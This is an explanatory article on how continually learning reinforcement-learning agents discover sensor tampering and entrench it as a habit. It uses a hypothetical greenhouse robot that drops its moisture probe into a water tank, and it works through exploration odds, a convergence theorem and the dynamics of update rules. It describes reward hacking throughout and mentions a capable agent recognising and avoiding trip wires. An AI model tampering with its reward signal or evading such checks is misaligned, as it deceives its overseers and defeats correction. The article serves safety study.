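# How continually learning agents discover sensor tampering and make it a habit

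## An agent that keeps learning from a sensor it can reach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers use to score the agent's actions. In a video game, it can come straight from the game's code. A robot in a building or a field has no built-in score, so its designers often compute the reward from a sensor, such as a camera, scale or thermometer. Because the sensor is in the same environment as the robot, some of the robot's actions may raise the reading without doing any of the work the designers wanted to measure. Such actions are called sensor tampering. They matter most for agents that keep learning after deployment, because such an agent can stumble on one during normal operation, and the reward that follows trains it to do the same again.

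In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a greenhouse robot waters several beds of seedlings. It has a hose, an arm with a gripper, and a soil-moisture probe that it carries from bed to bed. Every ten minutes, its control program reads the probe and uses the reading, from 0 (completely dry) to 100 (fully wet), as the robot's reward for that interval. A well-watered bed reads about 35. An open water tank stands at the end of the aisle, within reach of the arm. If the robot lifts the probe out of the soil and drops it into the tank, the reading rises to 100 and stays there while the seedlings dry out.

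### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent receives information about its situation, called the state. For the greenhouse robot, this might be the position of the arm, the time of day and the latest reading. The agent picks an action and receives a reward and a new state in response. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which takes the state as input. The policy is usually a neural network, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

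A single reward is a poor guide to that sum, since a good action may pay off only later. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore distinguishes the reward, an immediate measure of performance, from the value, which measures performance in the long run. Many algorithms spend most of their effort on estimating values. They also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

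G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1 (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now when γ is 0.9, and about nine tenths as much when γ is 0.99.

Making the robot more far-sighted does not keep the probe in the soil. At γ = 0.99, a robot that holds its bed at 35 forever collects 35/(1 − 0.99) = 3,500, and a robot that leaves the probe in the tank collects 10,000. At γ = 0.9, the sums are 350 and 1,000. The ratio stays the same because the robot learns only from the probe's reading, and dead seedlings don't lower that reading while the probe is in the tank.

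This is the difference between observed reward, which the agent trains on, and true reward, which measures how well its actions did what its designers intended. The agent never sees the true reward. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes the two are equal. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with a function that turns true reward into a possibly false observed one. The assumption usually holds by construction in a simulator. In robotics laboratories, as *REALab* points out, it often holds because the robot works in a space physically separate from the machines that compute its reward. The greenhouse robot has no such separation. It has to hold its own reward sensor in its gripper because moving the probe is part of its job.

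The loop also requires exploration, which means sometimes trying actions other than the one the agent currently judges best. The agent must do this because it does not know at the outset which actions bring reward. In the simplest form of exploration, the agent picks a small share of its actions at random.

### When learning does not end

Most famous learning systems had stopped learning by the time they performed. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played with a policy that its developers had already fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern train-then-fix. Suppose a greenhouse robot of this kind knocks its probe into the tank. The log shows a strange jump, someone takes the probe out, and the next day the robot waters as it did before, because its fixed policy did not change in response to the accident.

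A continual learner keeps updating its policy from experience for as long as it is in use. The standard definition, from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), is that a problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if "the best agents never stop learning". The paper describes every agent as if it were searching through a set of policies, which for a neural network is all the possible settings of its weights. Some agents settle on one policy, while a continual learner goes on switching forever. In practice the difference can depend on the step size, the fraction by which one experience moves the agent's estimate towards the new value. The agent keeps switching policies unless its designers let the step size shrink to zero, which leaves it with a fixed policy.

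An agent that keeps learning can adapt when joints wear, seasons change, owners change their minds about what they want, or situations arise that weren't in the training data. Behdin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly gains friction. The fixed policy failed, but the continual learner kept up. More agents would learn this way if developers adopted proposals to train them on grounded rewards, which are measurements taken from the world instead of human judgements. But Behdin and colleagues limit their case to deployments where the reward signal exists and can be trusted, and they concede that a decaying sensor may corrupt whatever the agent learns. This limit matters a great deal for the greenhouse, because whether anyone can trust the probe depends on what the robot does with it, and the robot's behaviour keeps changing as it learns.

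Tampering is a different problem under these conditions, partly because there is no final policy to inspect. An engineer can test and approve the robot on Monday, and by Friday a different policy is controlling the hose. The agent also has to keep exploring, since an action that was useless in winter may be the right one in July, and it would never find out if it didn't try the action again. So every day of service carries some chance that the arm will move in an unusual way.

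A real greenhouse also has no resets. When a simulated episode ends, the next one begins with the probe back in the soil, but a real probe stays where the robot left it until something moves it. Kumar and colleagues reproduce this property in simulated worlds that store the reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push like any other object. Pushing one block falsifies the reading only until the next score is written, because writing a score puts that block back in its place, but pushing the other falsifies every later reading.

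The agent also learns from a world that its own past actions have altered. Once the robot has put the probe in the tank, every new reading measures the tank instead of the soil. Moving the probe raises the robot's reward and also cuts off the soil data that might have corrected the robot.

### What counts as tampering

Sensor tampering means acting on a sensor or its surroundings so that its reading no longer tracks what its designers installed it to measure. A tampering action is an action or short sequence of actions that does this.

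The definition of tampering has to cover the probe in the tank even though the probe works perfectly, since it is surrounded by water and reports water. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem for a camera with a picture held in front of it, which still shows whatever is in front of it. The paper compares the reading with the features of the world that matter for the task, and allows for an intended range of variation. An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but nobody would call that tampering. Likewise, the greenhouse robot stays within the intended range when it moves the probe from one bed to the next, but not when it drops the probe into the tank. The paper also describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its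 destination, and stops driving.

A sensor fault that the robot did not cause looks the same in the log. For example, fertiliser salts might build up on the probe until it reads 60 in dry soil, and a continual learner may draw bad lessons from the false reading. Faults are harder to separate from tampering when they depend on the agent's behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated running robot whose downward-facing speed sensor overestimates when the front of the body dips close to the ground at high speed. An agent that learns to dip has turned this fault into a way of tampering. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that a feedback mechanism needs. They can, however, measure how far the reading is from the truth and which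 policies increase that error.

Exploiting a badly chosen metric leaves the sensor intact. The greenhouse robot might flood a bed until the probe reads 90 and the roots rot. The reading is accurate, but the designers made the mistake of rewarding wetness without an upper limit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case, a hypothetical cleaning robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward rises with the amount of bleach it uses.

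Finally, an agent may alter the program that computes the reward. Suppose the arm presses the keys on the control box and changes the conversion table so that every reading earns 100. The probe still correctly reads 12 in dry soil, but the reward computed from that reading is wrong. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward program and tampering with its input as separate problems. The older word "wireheading" often covers both, and comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

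These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. One cleans a salty probe, rewrites a bad formula and locks a control box. Fastening the probe in the bed might prevent tampering with the probe itself, but the definition also covers tampering with a sensor's surroundings. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that the object appeared grasped. The gripper did not alter the camera, but the image no longer showed reliably whether it was holding anything.

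### From the first find to repair

The problem has been documented since at least 2016, when Amodei and colleagues observed that even the most abstract reward has to be computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a circuit. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with that device, as when a game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score. They added that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop", which could cause further trouble for agents that operate over a long time. They did not test this claim experimentally, and they thought that the problem might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct it without much harm. They treated dangerous exploration as a separate problem, with the example of a robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The two problems combine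 in a continual learner, because an exploratory action that tampers with the sensor may break nothing and still damage the agent's policy.

"Won't be inclined to stop" summarizes a process with five stages. The first is discovery, when the greenhouse robot, while exploring with its arm, drops the probe into the tank and receives 100 instead of the usual 35. Next is first reinforcement, the update in which the learning algorithm uses that experience to make the action more likely. Entrenchment follows if more repetitions and updates make the tank a regular part of the policy. Detection comes when the overseers notice, perhaps because the seedlings wilt, and the time since the first tampering is the detection delay. The last stage is repair, which takes more than putting the probe back in the soil, because the policy that moved it to the tank is still in place and will move it there again.

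An agent can discover tampering, be rewarded for it and make it a habit without intending to deceive or understanding the sensor. A random movement can lead to the discovery, and updates computed from the observed reward then reinforce the behavior. The network need not represent the probe as a sensor or its reading as information about soil. Kumar and colleagues note that random exploration can corrupt the feedback even of agents whose design gives them no incentive to tamper, and Everitt and colleagues, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". Understanding would speed up discovery, since a more capable agent could find the tank by planning instead of by luck. It could also change the later stages. Amodei and colleagues suggest planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires for tampering, but warn that a sufficiently capable agent might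 recognize a trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

No single kind of evidence covers all the stages of this account. Researchers can work out mathematically what an update rule does with one unusually large reward, but they have to assume that the agent has already received it. They can follow an agent from discovery to entrenchment in small simulated worlds, but they have usually built in the tampering action. In Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), tampering is one of seven available actions, so the agent can discover it much more easily than an arm in a greenhouse could. Training runs with language models can show when an exploit appears, but the model typically exploits software, not a physical sensor. Some deployed systems learn from live feedback. Behdin and colleagues describe a code-completion tool that is rewarded for accepted suggestions and a Lyft system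 for matching drivers to riders that is rewarded for completed rides, but neither has a probe it could pick up. Physical robots do have such sensors, but most stop learning before they enter service, so there is little direct evidence about the greenhouse case.

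## How soon exploration finds a tampering action

The greenhouse robot can't make a habit of putting its probe in the water tank until it has done so once. How long that takes depends mainly on p, the chance that the robot performs a tampering action at any one step. If p stays the same and the steps are independent, the robot gets through n steps without a discovery with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

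1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the average wait is 1/p steps. As long as p is above zero, the chance tends to 1 as n grows. An agent that explores only during training has a limited n, but a continual learner's n grows for as long as the robot is in service.

Designers can escape this result by making p exactly zero, for example with a bracket that keeps the probe away from the tank (a later section covers such limits). They can also make p fall over time, provided it falls fast enough. If pₜ is the chance at step t, discovery is certain when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit, and uncertain when the sum stays finite. With pₜ = 0.005/t, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of a discovery in the first billion steps is only about 10%. With pₜ = 0.005/t², the sum stays below 0.0083, and the chance stays below 1% forever. However, the robot then soon stops trying anything new,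 including actions it would need to try when the season changes.

### The waiting time in the greenhouse

Suppose the robot chooses one of ten actions every second. It picks at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action it currently judges best. Researchers call this method ε-greedy, where ε is the share of random choices. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) describes it as perhaps the simplest and most widely adopted exploration strategy. If one of the ten actions puts the probe in the tank, and the robot picks it only by chance, the probability of tampering at each step is p = 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005. The average wait is then 200 steps, a little over three minutes, and the chance of a discovery within 600 steps is about 95%. The reward arrives at the next ten-minute reading, provided the probe is still in the tank. Discovery is even faster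 in the simulated worlds that Metoyer used, because a policy that chooses uniformly among the seven actions tampers about 91 times in a 640-step episode.

A real arm would need several movements, such as closing the gripper on the probe, lifting it, swinging over the tank and letting go. If the robot makes each of these moves only by random choice, the chance of all four in a row is 0.005⁴, or 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per attempt. The average wait is then 1.6 billion steps, or about 51 years for one robot making one decision a second. For a fleet of 1,000 robots that pool their experience to train one policy, the average wait is under 19 days. Some deployed learners are much bigger. The code-completion tool that Behdin and colleagues describe handles over 400 million requests a day, so an output with odds of one in 1.6 billion would occur about every four days.

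The figure of 51 years is also too long for this greenhouse, because the robot's normal policy already includes gripping and lifting the probe to carry it from bed to bed. Only the swing and the release have to happen by chance, and the odds of both are one in 40,000 each time the robot is holding the probe near the tank. The four moves also don't have to be consecutive. If nothing undoes a finished move, the robot waits about 200 steps for each one, or 800 steps in all. The normal policy would probably undo some of them, for instance by pushing the probe back into the soil, so the true wait is somewhere between 800 and 1.6 billion steps.

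The tank's distance from the robot's usual route also matters. Dabney and colleagues simulated an agent on an open grid whose policy was to walk straight down from the top. Even when it chose half its actions at random, the agent was extremely unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. A tank at the end of an aisle that the robot never visits is fairly safe from random exploration. But a continual learner's policy keeps changing, and a new watering route past the tank would raise p even if the robot explored the same way as before.

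### When part of the way already pays

The calculation for four moves assumed that the first three earn nothing, but many sensors respond by degrees. If the robot happens to park its arm where it shades the soil around the probe, the soil dries more slowly and the probe reads 37 instead of 35. A hose left dripping beside the probe raises the reading to 45, a probe standing in a puddle reads 70, and a probe in the tank reads 100.

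Each of these is a single random action away from the one before. The robot finds the shaded position after about 200 steps, and the updates that follow make it part of the normal policy. The robot then needs only one more lucky action to discover the drip. Four such finds take about 800 steps of exploration. The learning between them takes longer, since the control program reads the probe only every ten minutes. If each of the three habits on the way to the tank took 50 readings to form, the robot would get there after about a day, instead of 51 years.

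This works only if the reading rises at every stage. If the robot first has to pull the probe out of the soil and the reading drops to 0, learning makes that move less likely, and the robot again has to complete the whole sequence by luck. Engineers assessing how exposed a sensor is should therefore look at the reading at each stage of the tampering as well as the number of moves.

### How the exploration strategy changes the odds

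Random choice can produce any sequence of actions, but a particular long sequence is very unlikely. Dabney and colleagues propose repeating a randomly chosen action for a random number of steps. This makes tampering much quicker to find when it requires one long movement, such as four swings of the arm in the same direction. Under ordinary ε-greedy, the wait for four identical swings is about 1.6 billion steps. If one in ten random choices lasts for four steps or more, the wait falls to around 2,000 steps.

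Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the agent's learned estimate of the action's value and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose the robot estimates its best action at 35 and dropping the probe in the tank, which it has never tried, at 0. At τ = 5 it picks the tank about once in 1,100 choices, and at τ = 2.5 about once in 1.2 million. If its network wrongly treats the drop as similar to planting the probe in a bed and estimates it at 30, the chance at τ = 5 rises to about 27%. A designer can therefore make tampering rare by lowering the temperature, but only while the estimate stays low.

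Softmax is no better than random choice at finding a reward that lies many steps away. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), which analyses a long chain of states, shows that softmax acts uniformly at random until it first reaches the reward. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call such methods dithering. They test them on a grid of N rows, where the agent moves down one row per step, either left or right, and must go right every time to reach the reward. A random agent succeeds once in 2ᴺ episodes, which is about 1.1 quadrillion episodes for 50 rows. Optimistic or randomized strategies can solve the same task in the smallest possible number of episodes, according to *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration guided by uncertainty.

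An optimistic agent assumes that an action is excellent until it has tried it. A related method adds a count bonus to the reward, for example one proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. Both make the agent seek out what it hasn't done yet. Ten actions make 10,000 four-move sequences, so a robot could try them all in at most 40,000 steps, or about 11 hours, plus the time spent returning to its starting position. Afterwards the bonus shrinks, and p shrinks with it. In a greenhouse both may rise again, because a tank in a new place or a change of season creates states that the robot has never counted. The tampered reading is also new, because a probe that has always been in soil has never read 100. The robot therefore gets a bonus on top of the reward the first time it visits the tank.

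Curiosity-driven agents receive extra reward when they fail to predict what happens next, which can make distant goals much easier to find. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents had to cross a simulated maze of nine rooms and got a reward only at the end. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. A long tampering sequence with no reward along the way is the same kind of problem, so curiosity would shorten the search for it too.

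Curiosity can also reward an agent for making its sensor input unpredictable, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. The researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could not predict the next channel, so it kept earning curiosity reward for switching. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training. Something similar happened by accident in the same study, when two curiosity-driven players in the video game Pong learned to keep the ball going for so long that the emulator broke down and began to cycle through random background colours.

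A sensor that the robot can disturb is like a television with a remote control. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a similar setup in a simulated task with a car in a valley. They added an action that froze the car's true state and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. One curiosity method visited about 91% of the possible states without this action, but only 13% with it. The method was meant to ignore outside noise by rewarding surprise only about things the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this method is vulnerable to noise triggered by the agent's own actions, which always includes noise from tampering.

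Hou and colleagues' own method rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of surprise. Its coverage fell much less, from about 77% to 67%, over five runs. It would presumably stop a robot from shaking its probe to get random readings. But it would still reward the robot for learning to predict the steady reading of 100 at the tank, which is easy to learn. That curiosity reward would soon run out, but by then the robot would have discovered the much larger reward from the probe.

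Planning with a learned world model affects how soon an agent finds the tampering action more than any of these factors. Such an agent predicts the results of possible actions and searches through those predictions before it moves. If its model has learned that wetter surroundings give higher readings and that the tank holds water, the agent may go straight to the tank on its first attempt. If the model wrongly predicts a reading of 0 outside the soil, the agent may never go to the tank.

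*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes several idealized planners. One uses Thompson sampling: it draws a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A robot that gives 1% probability to hypotheses on which the tank gives the most reward, and draws a new hypothesis each day, would try the tank after about 100 days on average, and the wait would be roughly the same whether the tank takes four moves or forty.

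A planner can also decide that exploring isn't worth it. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe reward of ½ at each step or try an action that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. It should explore at the first step, because trying once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe reward. But if it tries at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the best plan is never to try again. A planning robot that gets enough reward from watering might leave the tank alone for the same reason.

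### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

That agent gives up the chance of ever finding the better reward. Cohen and colleagues study agents that don't give it up. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that follows computable probabilities, its expected discounted reward approaches the best it could achieve from wherever it has ended up. They prove that for such an agent and any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. E is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which a fixed plan of limited length would bring E about with at least some fixed probability.

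The paper is mainly concerned with the destruction of the agent, which explains the title. But E can be anything, including "the probe is in the tank when the control program reads it".

The theorem rests on what they call the No Heaven Assumption. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it requires that in the real environment the agent's expected reward never approaches the maximum for good. The proof has two steps:

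1. Suppose the agent tries some plan, such as carrying the probe to the tank, only a limited number of times. Now imagine a second environment that matches the real one up to that point, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out. In it, the agent would pass up the maximum reward for the rest of time, so it would not be optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every environment therefore has to try the plan infinitely often.
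2. Each attempt brings about E with a probability of at least some δ above zero. The chance that E still hasn't happened after m attempts is at most (1 − δ)ᵐ, which goes to 0.

The first step is that, for these agents, p cannot be zero or fall too fast while E remains accessible. The second is the waiting-time formula from the start of this section.

The tank may break the assumption, since a probe left in water gives the maximum reward indefinitely. This doesn't help the designers, because if the tank stays within reach and nothing else gives as much reward, an agent whose reward approaches the best achievable must eventually use it. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even when such a "heaven" exists.

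No actual robot meets the definition, though, and the theorem gives no time limit, so even E might need longer than the greenhouse's lifetime. Ordinary ε-greedy agents don't meet the definition either. Cohen and colleagues note that when random choices become rarer as 1/t, an agent can miss features of its environment that appear very rarely. An engineer therefore can't use the theorem to predict when, or even whether, a given robot will find its tank. But the theorem does mean that no designer can guarantee both that a robot will eventually earn as much observed reward as possible in any environment and that it will never tamper with a sensor it can still reach.

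### Whether a trained policy would stay away

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that real agents will not try every action at least once, because an agent that did would soon destroy itself. He concludes that they will not try wireheading either. If so, theorems that assume an agent tries everything don't apply to real agents. Cohen and colleagues start from the same danger and also regard an agent that stops exploring as reasonable.

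Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations in a network led to it, and these need not include any thought about reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press reinforces the robot's ways of finding and moving trash. Later the robot becomes able to work out that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button again. By then it makes decisions in order to deal with trash, so it has no reason to press the button and a good reason to avoid a habit that would leave trash lying around. On this view, p drops towards zero because the trained policy steers its exploration away from the sensor.

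He considers the case where the robot hits the button by accident early in training. He accepts that the robot would then become more likely to hit it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. This advice is hard to follow in the greenhouse, where the robot has held its reward sensor in its gripper since the first day.

The argument also depends on where the exploration comes from. Under ε-greedy, a random number generator picks 5% of the actions, so p for a one-step tampering action would still be 0.005 however strongly the robot preferred healthy seedlings. A trained aversion to tampering affects only the other 95% of actions, so it can interrupt a longer tampering sequence only if the policy chooses at least one of the steps.

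In a later note, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and learn no model of the world. His argument is stronger for these methods. Such an agent usually explores by sampling from its own policy, so training can make tampering very unlikely. But the probability has to become extremely small to prevent tampering throughout a long deployment. If it is one in a million per decision, a single robot that decides every second first tampers after about 12 days on average, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots after about 17 minutes. At one in a billion, the average wait is about 32 years for the single robot and 12 days for the fleet. Designers also often add a term to the training objective that rewards varied choices, which stops these probabilities from getting too small.

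The argument fits planning agents least well, because a planner that ranks its options by predicted reward will choose tampering as soon as its model predicts a high enough reward from it. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes a similar objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

A robot can refuse to tamper only if it recognizes tampering, and a simple learner may never recognize it if partial payoffs draw it gradually through shaded soil to the tank. Turner's account might well hold for a capable agent that understands its sensor before it can first misuse it. Neither his essay nor the theorem measures how long discovery takes in practice, but language-model training runs, covered later, provide some measurements for software exploits.

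If the policy directs its own exploration, p also depends on what has happened so far. Dabney and colleagues warn that bad exploratory decisions can damage the learned policy, which can lead to more bad exploration. A robot that has avoided the tank for years might have a p of one in a billion until the first accident, and a much higher p after the update that follows.

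## How one large reward becomes a lasting habit

After the greenhouse robot first drops its probe in the tank, it has a single unusual reward to learn from. How that reward changes its later behaviour depends on the update rule, the formula the learning algorithm uses to turn an experience into a change of policy. Under common rules and settings, one tampered reward can make tampering the preferred action, and undoing the change can take hundreds of further experiences.

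### One tampered reward in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted sum of rewards that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each experience, the algorithm changes the estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how far the outcome was from the estimate. The update is proportional to this error (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015, *Prioritized Experience Replay*), so a surprisingly large reward causes a large change in the estimate.

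Suppose the robot is always in the same state, makes one decision per reading, and can either work or tamper. Work earns 1, a tampered reading earns 100, and γ is 0.9. (The jump is larger than in the greenhouse, where the reward rose from 35 to 100, to make the effect easy to see.) The robot has learned that work is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It has never tampered, so its estimate for tampering is still its initial guess of 2.

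Now it tampers by accident and receives 100. The update moves the estimate towards 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is

2 + 0.1 × (109 − 2) = 12.7

After one sample, the robot now estimates that tampering is worth more than work, so it tampers at the next step without exploring.

With a step size of 0.01, one sample raises the value only to 3.07, and it takes 8 samples to pass 10. All 8 can come from the same accident, because many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. DQN, a deep Q-learning system that learned to play Atari video games, used each experience 8 times on average, according to Schaul and colleagues. An agent with this step size and DQN's replay rate could therefore change its preference after a single accident.

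At a step size of 0.001, the switch takes 78 samples. This only postpones the problem, because in this simple case nothing lowers the tampering estimate between accidents.

Once the robot prefers tampering, its estimate climbs towards 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. At a step size of 0.1, it gets halfway there after another 68 tampered readings, which takes a little over 11 hours at one reading every ten minutes.

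### Why unlearning takes longer

Suppose the estimate has reached 1,000 and an engineer then repairs the sensor so that tampering gives no reward. The robot tampers again and receives 0. The update moves the estimate towards 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, because the rule adds 0.9 times the highest estimated value at the next step, which is still the value of tampering. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls from 1,000 to 990.

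Each further try removes another 1%. If work's value stays at 10, the robot needs about 459 unrewarded tries, or just over three days of readings, before it prefers work again. If the update's target didn't include the inflated estimate, each try would remove 10%, and 44 tries would be enough.

The number of tries grows quickly with the number of tampered rewards the robot has already received:

| Tampered rewards received | Estimated value of tampering | Unrewarded tries before the robot prefers work |
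|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 24 |
| 11 | 107 | 236 |
| 69 | 501 | 390 |
| Very many | 1,000 | 459 |

The robot needs about 39 hours to unlearn less than two hours of tampering. Detecting tampering sooner helps a lot in the first hours but much less after the first day. A smaller step size slows both learning and unlearning. At 0.01, the robot needs 8 samples to start preferring tampering and, once its estimate has reached 1,000, about 4,600 to stop.

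These figures rest on several simplifications. A real robot passes through many states, its readings are noisy, and a neural network doesn't store a separate number for each action, so updating one estimate also shifts others. Work's value also wouldn't stay at 10 if the robot sometimes worked during the period of tampering. The rule would raise it towards 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901, because the robot could tamper right afterwards. After the repair, the two estimates would fall together, and the robot would alternate between working and tampering. It would still need the same 459 unrewarded tries at tampering, but they would take longer because it would work in between.

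This also assumes that the robot keeps trying. If the engineer instead installs a bracket that keeps the probe out of the tank, the robot never experiences an unrewarded attempt and the estimate stays at 1,000. The bracket stops the behaviour, but if someone removes it a year later, the robot may go straight back to the tank.

### The same find under a policy gradient

In the simplest policy-gradient method, each action has a preference score θ(a), and the policy chooses action a with a probability π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)). Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the update for a problem with a single state:

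change in θ(a) = η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

Here η is the step size and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The change grows with the size of the reward and with the probability of the action. The average change is tiny for a very rare action because the agent almost never samples it.

When the agent does sample tampering, the probability of tampering again can rise sharply. Suppose the robot tampers with a probability of 0.5%, η is 0.01, and the algorithm subtracts the usual reward of 1 from every reward before computing the update. Work then has no effect on the scores, and a tampered reading counts as 99. The first tampered reading raises the probability of tampering to about 3.5%, the second to about 20% and the third to about 54%. On average, the robot takes 200 steps to tamper the first time, another 29 to tamper the second time and another 5 to tamper the third time.

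If the initial probability is one in a million, the first accident raises it to only about seven in a million. Each early accident multiplies the odds by about seven, so all the later waits together last only about a sixth as long as the first. For a reward this large, most of the time goes to waiting for the first accident, even under a rule that looks much more cautious than Q-learning.

Recovery is slow here too. Suppose an engineer repairs the sensor when the robot is tampering 99.9% of the time. Tampering now gives a reward of 0 and work gives 1, so work is better by only 1, whereas tampering used to be better by 99. The robot also tries work only once in a thousand steps. Under the average form of the update, it needs about 51,000 steps to get back to working half the time.

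With many states, the update also depends on how often the agent visits each one, as the formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows. A robot that spends most of its time at the tank gets few updates about what to do at the beds. Learning can be extremely slow as a result. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs an example in which the score of the best action keeps falling early in training.

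Some faster methods may never recover. The natural policy gradient, in the sampled form that Mei and colleagues analyse, divides the reward by the probability of the action, so a rare action gets a larger push. They prove that this method has a positive probability of settling permanently on any available action, including the worst. They attribute this to a "vicious circle" in which sampling an action makes it more likely, so the agent samples it more often. Under the same conditions, the ordinary softmax gradient converges in probability to the best action, though slowly. Their proofs cover noise-free rewards in a single state, so they don't show how often a real robot would get stuck. They note that researchers often interpret PPO, a widely used algorithm, as a version of the natural policy gradient.

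### What clipping, normalisation and large batches change

Engineers often limit the effect of unusual rewards for reasons unrelated to tampering. The most drastic method is to clip the reward itself. DQN clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so a ghost worth up to 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted as 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that such an agent mostly maximises how often it gets rewards instead of their sum. In the example above, work and tampering would both earn a reward of 1, so tampering would have no advantage. But in the greenhouse, where readings run from 0 to 100, the robot could no longer distinguish a well-watered bed from a nearly dry one.

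Clipping only the TD error keeps this information. With a step size of 0.1 and errors limited to 1, each tampered sample raises the estimate by 0.1, so the robot needs about 80 samples instead of one before it prefers tampering. Unlearning also slows down. Bringing the estimate from 1,000 back to 10 takes about 9,900 tries instead of 459. Clipping the error is therefore more useful when the team notices the problem early.

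Normalisation rescales rewards or learning targets by their recent average and spread. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that with their method, a rescaled target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β), where β controls how quickly the average and spread adapt. For β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, however large the reward. This prevents a very large first update. But the method preserves the original scale in the network's final output, so the agent can still learn that tampering is worth 1,000.

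Many policy-gradient programs normalise within each batch of experiences, and *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) lists this among the usual implementation choices. The program subtracts the batch average from each advantage, the estimate of how much better an action did than expected, and divides by the standard deviation. If one experience in a batch of N has a higher advantage than the others, which are all equal, its normalised advantage is √(N − 1), or about 3.9 for a batch of 16, regardless of the size of the payoff. An action that produces a tampered reading of 100 is therefore reinforced less than it would be without normalisation, but one that produces a reading of 37 among fifteen readings of 35 is reinforced just as strongly as the 100. Noise in the other readings would weaken this effect, but without that noise, normalisation can reinforce even the small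 first steps towards the tank, such as shading the soil.

Larger batches dilute a single accident, whose share of the averaged update in a batch of N experiences is about 1/√N with normalisation and 1/N without. However, a larger batch also contains more accidents if the robot keeps exploring at the same rate. At a probability of 0.005 per experience, a batch of 1,000 contains five on average. Larger batches therefore make it less likely that one accident decides the outcome, but they don't remove the average push towards tampering.

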